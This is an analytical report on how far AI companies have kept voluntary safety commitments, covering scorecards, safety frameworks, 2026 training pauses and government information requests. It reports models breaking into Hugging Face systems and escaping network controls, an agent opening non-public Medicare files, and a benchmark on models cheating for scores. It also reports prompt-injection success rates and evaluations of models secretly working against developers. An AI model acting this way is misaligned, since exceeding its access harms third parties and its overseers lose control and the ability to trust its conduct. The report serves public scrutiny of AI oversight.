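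Companies also have to carry out their frameworks. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's rating comes from its own answer to a survey, and the institute can't verify what companies tell it. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since 2025, so a company may now be keeping a weaker promise than the one it first published.

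### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise is against Google, which did publish a framework. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, to the public without a safety report. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. It published a short model card about three weeks after the release, but critics said the card included too little about tests for severe risks.

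That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through safety checks by UK AISI and other outside testers.

Google's reply was about testing, but much of the complaint was about publication. A company can test a model thoroughly without telling the public what the tests found. Calling the release experimental isn't a very good excuse either, because the label doesn't make a model that anyone can use less dangerous.

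But the letter's accusation is difficult to prove from the Seoul text, which requires companies to be open about how they carry out their frameworks but sets no deadline for reporting on each model. The White House commitments support the complaint better, because under them Google promised in 2023 to publish a report for every significant new public release within their scope. But they don't specify whether an experimental release counts or how late a report can be. An assessment that checked only whether a report existed would have counted Google as compliant three weeks after the launch.

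### Why the scorecards disagree

Several organisations regularly grade AI companies, but none of these grades was designed to measure whether companies keep their promises. The table compares some of the results for companies that made at least one of the two sets of promises.

| Company | White House score from Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | Test of flaw reporting, February 2024 | Seoul framework listed by METR, December 2025 | Overall grade from the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
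|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 12/20 | Yes | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 13/20 | Yes | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20/20 | Yes | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18/20 | Yes | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 6/20 | Yes | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 14/20 | Yes | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 5/20 | No | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 20/20 | Yes | Not graded |
| Inflection | 37% | 16/20 | No | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | Not tested | Yes | F |
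| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Did not sign | Not tested | No | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not tested | No | F |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has the broadest scorecard. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies in the areas they knew. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

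Only one of the 37 indicators is about keeping the Seoul commitments, and none is specifically about the White House commitments. Others measure things the companies never promised, such as answering the institute's survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. This is why Zhipu could get a higher grade than xAI even though xAI has published a framework and Zhipu has broken its promise to publish one. The institute says that Zhipu's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation, so Zhipu gets some credit for the rules it operates under.

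The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about their main models, including the training data, the computing power used and what happens after release. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. The 2025 edition added questions and several companies, including xAI, which tied for the lowest score at 14, so the drop doesn't show that every company became more secretive.

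IBM led that index by a wide margin with 95 points, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Yet IBM has no framework for severe risks, scored 53% on the White House commitments and got 5 out of 20 for handling reports of flaws. These results are compatible because a company can describe its training data in detail without having decided what it would do with a dangerous model. Companies also earn points on the index for disclosures that are not part of the White House or Seoul commitments.

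SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in risk management, rates the safety frameworks themselves and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It looks at how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them and decides who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when grading frameworks, although its own experts do the scoring. So when both find a framework weak, that is less evidence than if two separate investigations had agreed. The institute gave its highest framework grade, a B-, to Anthropic. It criticises even the fuller frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

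A newer kind of scorecard tests the models rather than company documents. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, has launched one with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures how often a model cheats to get a good score on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Google's larger Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text they process, while these attacks succeeded against one of Nvidia's open models 94.3% of the time. Nvidia didn't necessarily break a promise, since neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a minimum rate for resisting such attacks.

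## Did the promises change how models were tested and released?

The promises changed which documents companies published and, in at least one case, which safeguards a company built. There is much less evidence that a promise stopped a company from training or releasing a model. Several companies slowed down in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

It is hard to judge whether the promises changed how models were tested and released, mainly because a company can promise what it already does. OpenAI was already publishing system cards when it promised to, so we can learn little about the promise's effect from its later cards.

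A promise is more likely to have had an effect if the promised practice began soon afterwards, if companies that made the promise behaved differently from similar companies that didn't, or if keeping it was expensive. Each of these signs can mislead. A scandal in the same month could explain a new practice, companies that already meant to comply are the most likely to sign, and a company can spend a lot on safety for reasons unrelated to its promises. The most convincing evidence would be a company naming a published rule as the reason it acted, at a time when it would rather have carried on.

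### Frameworks that arrived on the deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025, or at least its deadline, very probably led some companies to publish one. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit that month in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 had launched frameworks and xAI had produced a draft. The timing is good evidence because companies this different are unlikely to have all decided independently to publish the same kind of document at once.

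This doesn't apply to the first companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, before Seoul. If Anthropic is right that its example encouraged them, they were imitating a competitor rather than keeping a promise to a government.

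A framework also changes nothing about a model until somebody acts on it. The best example from before 2026 is Anthropic. Its policy required the company to have a matching set of safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. One set, called ASL-3, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to comply with this standard. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after it first published the policy.

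In this case, Anthropic says it acted because of a rule, and the rule came well before the action. But the only evidence for that connection is Anthropic's own statement, and a company has other reasons not to help anyone make a nerve agent. Some competitors built similar classifiers, which could mean that they copied Anthropic or that Anthropic would have built its own without the rule.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it began to apply it. On 14 May 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that weapons risks came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well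 be correct, but the timing makes the policy look less like a fixed standard that the company had to meet.

### Government testing before release

Testing arrangements became more formal in the United States after the slow start in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

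The 2026 agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, companies may give the government versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because a model that refuses to write malware can look harmless in a test but still write it for anyone who gets past the refusal.

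Signing the White House commitments didn't predict which companies would give CAISI access. Only two of the sixteen signatories had an agreement with it by the end of 2024. Google and Microsoft made the commitments in July 2023 but took almost three years to reach agreements. xAI, which never made the commitments, signed its agreement on the same day they did.

Fear of regulation fits the date better. That same week, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of models before release, apparently because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Loesel, who opposes compulsory review, argued that voluntary testing made it unnecessary, and the companies may have hoped that officials would agree. But agreements like these probably take longer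 than a week to negotiate, so the news report can't be the whole explanation.

Testers can also have access to a product without having much influence over its release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The testers improved the product, but that is a smaller effect than changing a decision about whether to release one.

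CAISI is a small agency and may struggle to do more. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that it could review every model if companies submitted them up to 90 days before release, as a draft executive order envisaged. Companies recently released six models in three months, they note. They also point out that a company that waits for the testers releases its model later than a competitor that doesn't. Because companies have this reason not to wait, a launch delayed by a CAISI finding would be strong evidence that the testing had an effect. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so the public would probably hear of such a delay only if the company announced it, and companies have more reason to announce a quick fix than a dispute with CAISI.

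### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic says it could introduce safeguards like ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost. Its promise to stop development could have cost far more, and the company withdrew it in February 2026.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities outrun the company's safety procedures. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

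Version 3.0 has no such general commitment. In an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which involve what it calls highly capable models:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
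- **Every competitor is careful.** All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument themselves. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

This leaves out the case where a careless competitor is close behind, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. The bar for "highly capable" is also high. For now, a model qualifies if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

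Anthropic's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. The thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. A single company may also be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also found that governments had become more interested in competitiveness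 than in safety.

Williams and Freund describe another argument for the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. A strict promise could therefore leave the public less informed about the risks.

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some had concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and added in a second post that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments.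 He conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was.

The earlier texts partly support Karnofsky, because the old pledge was already conditional. As Williams and Freund describe, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 replaced the strong default safeguards with weaker ones that Anthropic will strengthen if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead.

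Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they thought the pledge had made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. In the end, they preferred an honest retreat to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They noted that Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. They worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the reports.

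The policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did while compliance was manageable, but the company dropped the demanding part before anyone could see whether it would follow through. Similarly, Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons and officially dropped that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics, according to Wildeford.

Anthropic partly softened the change in April 2026 by clarifying that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. By July, it said it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That commitment is very hard to break, because Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it, and still have kept its word.

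### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI had written a similar exception into its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

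Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism. Each company could cite another's low standards as a reason to lower its own. The conditions reduce this risk in theory, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The framework was loose even without the clause. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it clearer than the previous version but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

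The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful of the conditions because it would let outsiders see when the clause is used. OpenAI did not mention the clause when it explained its decisions in August 2026, and it was tightening its requirements at the time. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later said that suspending training had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed common standards as a remedy. Anthropic had made a similar argument for withdrawing its pledge, although OpenAI made it after pausing training rather than as a reason not to pause.

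Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should have to document a structured argument about safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It was still working on a framework to codify this.

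### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in the best-known of the incidents that led to the Accord's promise on hacking. Some developers then stopped work, as the strictest promises had described.

OpenAI explained most of its decisions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports how long a later stoppage lasted.

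| What stopped | Reason the company gave | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, July | The Hugging Face incident | Some resumed under new controls within weeks, while others needed further changes |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, summer | The incident, and early evidence about a new model called Astra | Ended after two weeks |
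| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, summer | The same | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI's work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, August | Astra's possible hacking ability | Much of it still paused on 18 August; OpenAI released Astra in September |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | A model in training got limited internet access on 20 September | Ended after 11 days |
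| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn | More time needed to meet safety standards | OpenAI listed it as held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic's pretraining of new frontier models, reported in December | Anthropic says the decision was independent of any security incident | A delay of six weeks |

The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that a published framework made a difference. For hacking, "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, describes a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at that level. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, applied its strictest security rules to work with the model, and kept much of that work paused until it met them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September) confirmed the Critical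 rating, the first of its kind. OpenAI had published the rule more than a year earlier, and following it delayed the company's own research.

But the framework wasn't the only reason OpenAI slowed down. The company named the Hugging Face incident alongside Astra as a reason, although it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The rating also didn't prevent Astra's release, but it led to stronger safeguards first, which is how the framework is supposed to work. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can reject recommendations about safeguards, subject to oversight by a board committee.

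The framework worked less well for the models that broke into Hugging Face, which did not include Astra. The main one was an internal research model. Two critics, a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it appeared to have already met the Critical threshold. Johnson said it had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions.

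If these critics are right, OpenAI's own rules required stronger protection before the incident, and the company failed to apply them. If they are wrong, a model can break into another company's systems without reaching the framework's highest danger level, which would make the framework's thresholds a poor guide to when a company should stop. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools.

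There is also some doubt about who was applying the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. The company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a model had got around the network controls. The stoppage didn't require anyone to decide whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because OpenAI attributes it to its safety standards but was still writing some of them down in late September. The hold also applies to only one version of the model, and Gray Swan's tracker already has scores for a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra.

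Bad publicity and fear of regulation probably played some part in all this, but their share is hard to estimate. OpenAI took its two-week pause before announcing it, so the pause wasn't only a gesture, though the company must have known that the news would come out. The measures also took substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

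Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had withdrawn its general pause pledge in February. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It later delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any incident. Outsiders can't easily check whether either of the two situations in its appendix applied, but if neither did, Anthropic delayed a model without having promised to.

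Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does this and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. Either way, companies can slow down without a pledge, so when a company that made one pauses, the pledge may not be the reason.

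### Outside assessors after the Accord

The Accord of September 2026 may already have changed how OpenAI lets outsiders test its models. On 16 November, seven weeks after signing, the company reached agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It told them they could see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work required it, and could talk to the staff responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years but had given them less access. The company said the new assessments supported its commitments under the Accord.

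Other causes are possible. California sued OpenAI around the same time over the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised on 12 September, before the Accord existed, that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI linked them to the Accord and did not mention his pledge, which thezvi takes as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker commitment. If so, the Accord helped to produce the assessments and also gave OpenAI an easier standard to measure them against.

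Apollo's terms show how much independence the assessors have. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

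## What have governments learned by asking companies for information?

Governments have learned more from questioning AI companies than the public can see. Companies have often published their answers to voluntary requests, while agencies have kept most answers to compulsory ones confidential. A few requests led companies to make changes, but it is hard to find a new rule or court case that clearly resulted from one.

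### Britain's request before Bletchley

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas. These included testing, the security of model weights, checks on training data, and what the government called responsible capability scaling. A company that practises responsible capability scaling decides in advance which risks to watch for, whom to tell if they appear, and how dangerous a model must be before it slows or stops work on that model.

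The UK government asked "several leading AI companies" for their safety policies, though no law obliged them to answer. Anthropic first replied in a letter dated 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. On 27 October the government announced policies from six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists a seventh, from Inflection. Officials did not name the companies they had asked, so we can't tell whether any declined.

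The government published a list of recommended practices on the same day, and outside reviewers used it to grade the companies' answers. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues) reports how fifteen researchers scored six of the companies on 42 practices. A company got two points for each practice it met, one for each it may have met, and none for each it failed to meet.

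| Company | Score | Where it lost many of its points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Training data; it seems to have thought the question was about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling; its policy was still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling; it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling; its policy was unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting; it did not mention model cards or commit to outside audits |
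| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights, and preventing misuse |

Anthropic's score of 82% means that it earned 69 of the 84 available points, not that it met 82% of the practices. A company could earn 69 points by clearly meeting as few as 27 practices and maybe meeting the other 15. The scores also measure how fully a company wrote about a practice, and Anthropic had written its letter three weeks before the government published the list. Some low marks could therefore be for questions that companies did not know they had to answer. A low score was not a breach, because the UK Government had said that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

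The answers still showed that only Anthropic, of the six companies, had published a policy on capability scaling. None of the six invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none had prepared to withdraw a model rapidly in a worst case. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought this might mean the practice was too vague.

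The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, gave a harsher review. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) found none of the policies "close to adequate", although some were importantly better than others. It also criticised the government for leaving independent risk assessments out of its request. This omission was a weakness because companies were describing their own precautions and nobody was checking their descriptions.

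The request did not lead to a binding British rule, but it probably led to a further promise. Seven months later, at a summit Britain co-hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which cover much the same topics as responsible capability scaling. The request had shown that most of the leading companies had no such document, and the Seoul promise gave them a deadline for writing one.

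### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, three days after the British publication, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made answering some of the same questions a legal duty. The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, certain powerful models (Federal Register, 2023).

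The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. The president can use it to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of an industry's capabilities, and to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. The president had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In the Federal Register (2024), BIS argued that makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, and that the government therefore needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable.

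Lawyers found the Act a promising tool for this. Bullock (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, placed it among the most useful powers the government already had. But Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, pointed out that the order grew out of wider concerns about "societal harms", and a law about military supply is an awkward basis for collecting information about those harms.

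#### What 10^26 operations means

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six, gives a common estimate of the total. By that estimate, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would be just above the threshold.

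The order also covered clusters of computers in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower because computers spend part of the time waiting for data. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the training threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

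BIS wrote in September 2024 that the general threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. Like the White House promises of July 2023, the duty targeted the next generation of models.

#### What companies had to report

A company developing a covered model had to tell the government about:

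- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protected;
- the results of red-team tests, along with any measures it had taken to make the model safer.

Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, the results had to cover tests for help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list closely follows the dangers named in the White House commitments three months earlier, but leaves out bias. Anyone who held a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

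The reporting duty covered the security of model weights, about which companies have published very little. Officials would have received each company's own account of its defences, which the government could have checked using its inspection powers under the Defense Production Act.

#### What companies filed

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that the government had used the Act to compel reports. Later that year, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, said that major developers and providers of computing power had sent initial answers.

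The best public evidence of what companies reported is a few lines from the U.S. Department of Commerce in October 2024. The department said that companies had notified it of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters, but it did not name the companies or the models. Hardly any model in use had reached the reporting threshold, so the test results may have concerned models still in development, or companies may have reported on smaller models too.

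The filings are not public. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. In July 2024, Holmes sent NIST a Freedom of Information Act request for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had filed (*AI disclosures*, Holmes 2024). The survey had been run by BIS, a different part of the same department. NIST replied, but no company's filing is known to have become public as a result.

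#### The rule that never arrived

The survey collected answers once. On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made reporting regular. Suppose the imaginary company Larkfield planned a training run above the threshold for August 2025:

1. By 15 April, Larkfield emails BIS to say that it plans a covered run within six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and Larkfield has 30 days to answer.
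3. If the answers are incomplete, Larkfield has 14 days to correct them. If BIS wants something clarified, it has seven.
4. Larkfield reports again every quarter. Once it has no more covered activity, it must confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it can stop.

The government would therefore have known about the run before it began, but the proposal gave it no power to stop the run or the model's release. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. If all fifteen companies had to report, that would average about 330 hours each.

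The Institute for Law & AI recommended the proposal to anyone who wanted to know how the United States was likely to regulate frontier AI. Comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A second Trump order, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind earlier actions that conflicted with the new policy. In early 2026, an online tracker of federal rules still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) document as a proposal, with no final version.

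The reporting duty thus lasted less than fifteen months and produced one known round of answers. The FRONTIER Act and California's Senate Bill 53 still use the same threshold figure. Their drafters had the official definition available and their wording is close to it, which suggests they borrowed the figure, though they could have arrived at a round number independently.

### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

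The FTC has two main ways to compel answers. In an investigation, it can send a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. Bullock counted the agency's consumer protection powers among the most promising for overseeing frontier AI.

The FTC's demand for information from OpenAI became public only through a leak, which the Washington Post published in July 2023. The agency wanted to know whether the company had harmed people through poor data security or through false statements about them in ChatGPT's answers. It also asked about a fault that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details that March. No public complaint against OpenAI is known to have followed, though the investigation could have influenced the company privately.

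In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about cloud companies' large investments in AI developers. A year later, FTC staff reported that these deals gave the cloud companies rights to revenue and some influence over their partners, and required the developers to spend much of the money on their investors' computing services. The report warned of possible harm to competition but did not announce a case or a rule.

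In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The following month Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them. It cited questions from regulators as one reason. Parents were also suing the company and newspapers were covering the suits, so the agency's order was probably only part of the cause. Still, this is one of the clearer cases of a company changing its product after officials asked about it.

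Neither study was about catastrophic risk. A company could have answered every question fully without mentioning biological weapons or an agent that escapes its test environment. The FTC may now be getting closer to those subjects. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an official had confirmed an industry-wide probe that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is too early to attribute any results to it.

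### Letters from legislators and attorneys general

An ordinary letter from a legislator has no legal force, but a company that ignores it may face a hearing or a subpoena. In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI after former employees criticised its approach to safety. They asked whether the company would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, and whether it would let the government test its next major model before release.

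Sam Altman responded publicly within two weeks. He repeated the 20% commitment, applying it to safety work across the whole company, and said that OpenAI was already working with the US AI Safety Institute on early access. OpenAI and the institute signed an agreement at the end of August. The letter led to a public statement that people could later hold OpenAI to, but if Altman's account is right, it didn't cause the agreement.

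State attorneys general can do more, because they can sue. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots and asked what it was doing about safety. A charity controlled OpenAI, so both officials were reviewing its plan to restructure its business, which gave them unusual leverage at the time. When they let the plan go ahead in October, OpenAI accepted conditions, including that a safety committee of the charity's board could stop the release of a model.

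No other request described here is known to have produced as big a concession. But OpenAI needed something from the two officials and had a strong reason to settle, so the concession shouldn't be credited to good questions. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in late 2026 also had other causes, since the Hugging Face incident was public knowledge by then.

### The European Commission's requests of August 2026

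The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information that month. The Act lets it ask for the technical documents that developers must keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline, and it can fine companies that give false or incomplete answers.

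If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The proposed American rule did not provide for officials to test a model, but BIS could have asked follow-up questions, and the Defense Production Act would have let the government check the answers against a company's records or take sworn testimony.

No rule, case or correction can yet be attributed to the August requests. The Act protects trade secrets in companies' answers, so outsiders may learn little before the Commission makes a formal decision. But the Commission's power to request information comes from a statute, so it should last longer than the American reporting duty, which rested on an executive order.

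### An agent in the Australian Medicare portal

Officials can only request information about an event if they know that something happened. Otherwise they depend on the company to tell them.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened.

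OpenAI took at least a month, and possibly three, to find out what its agent had done. A legal duty to report would not have fixed this failure of monitoring, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI then took between ten days and about six weeks to tell the government, a delay that a reporting deadline could have shortened.

The delay matters because the people running a portal need to find out which files the agent opened, whether it copied anything, and whether someone else could get in the same way. Many organisations delete their access logs after a few months, so a late warning can arrive after the evidence is gone.

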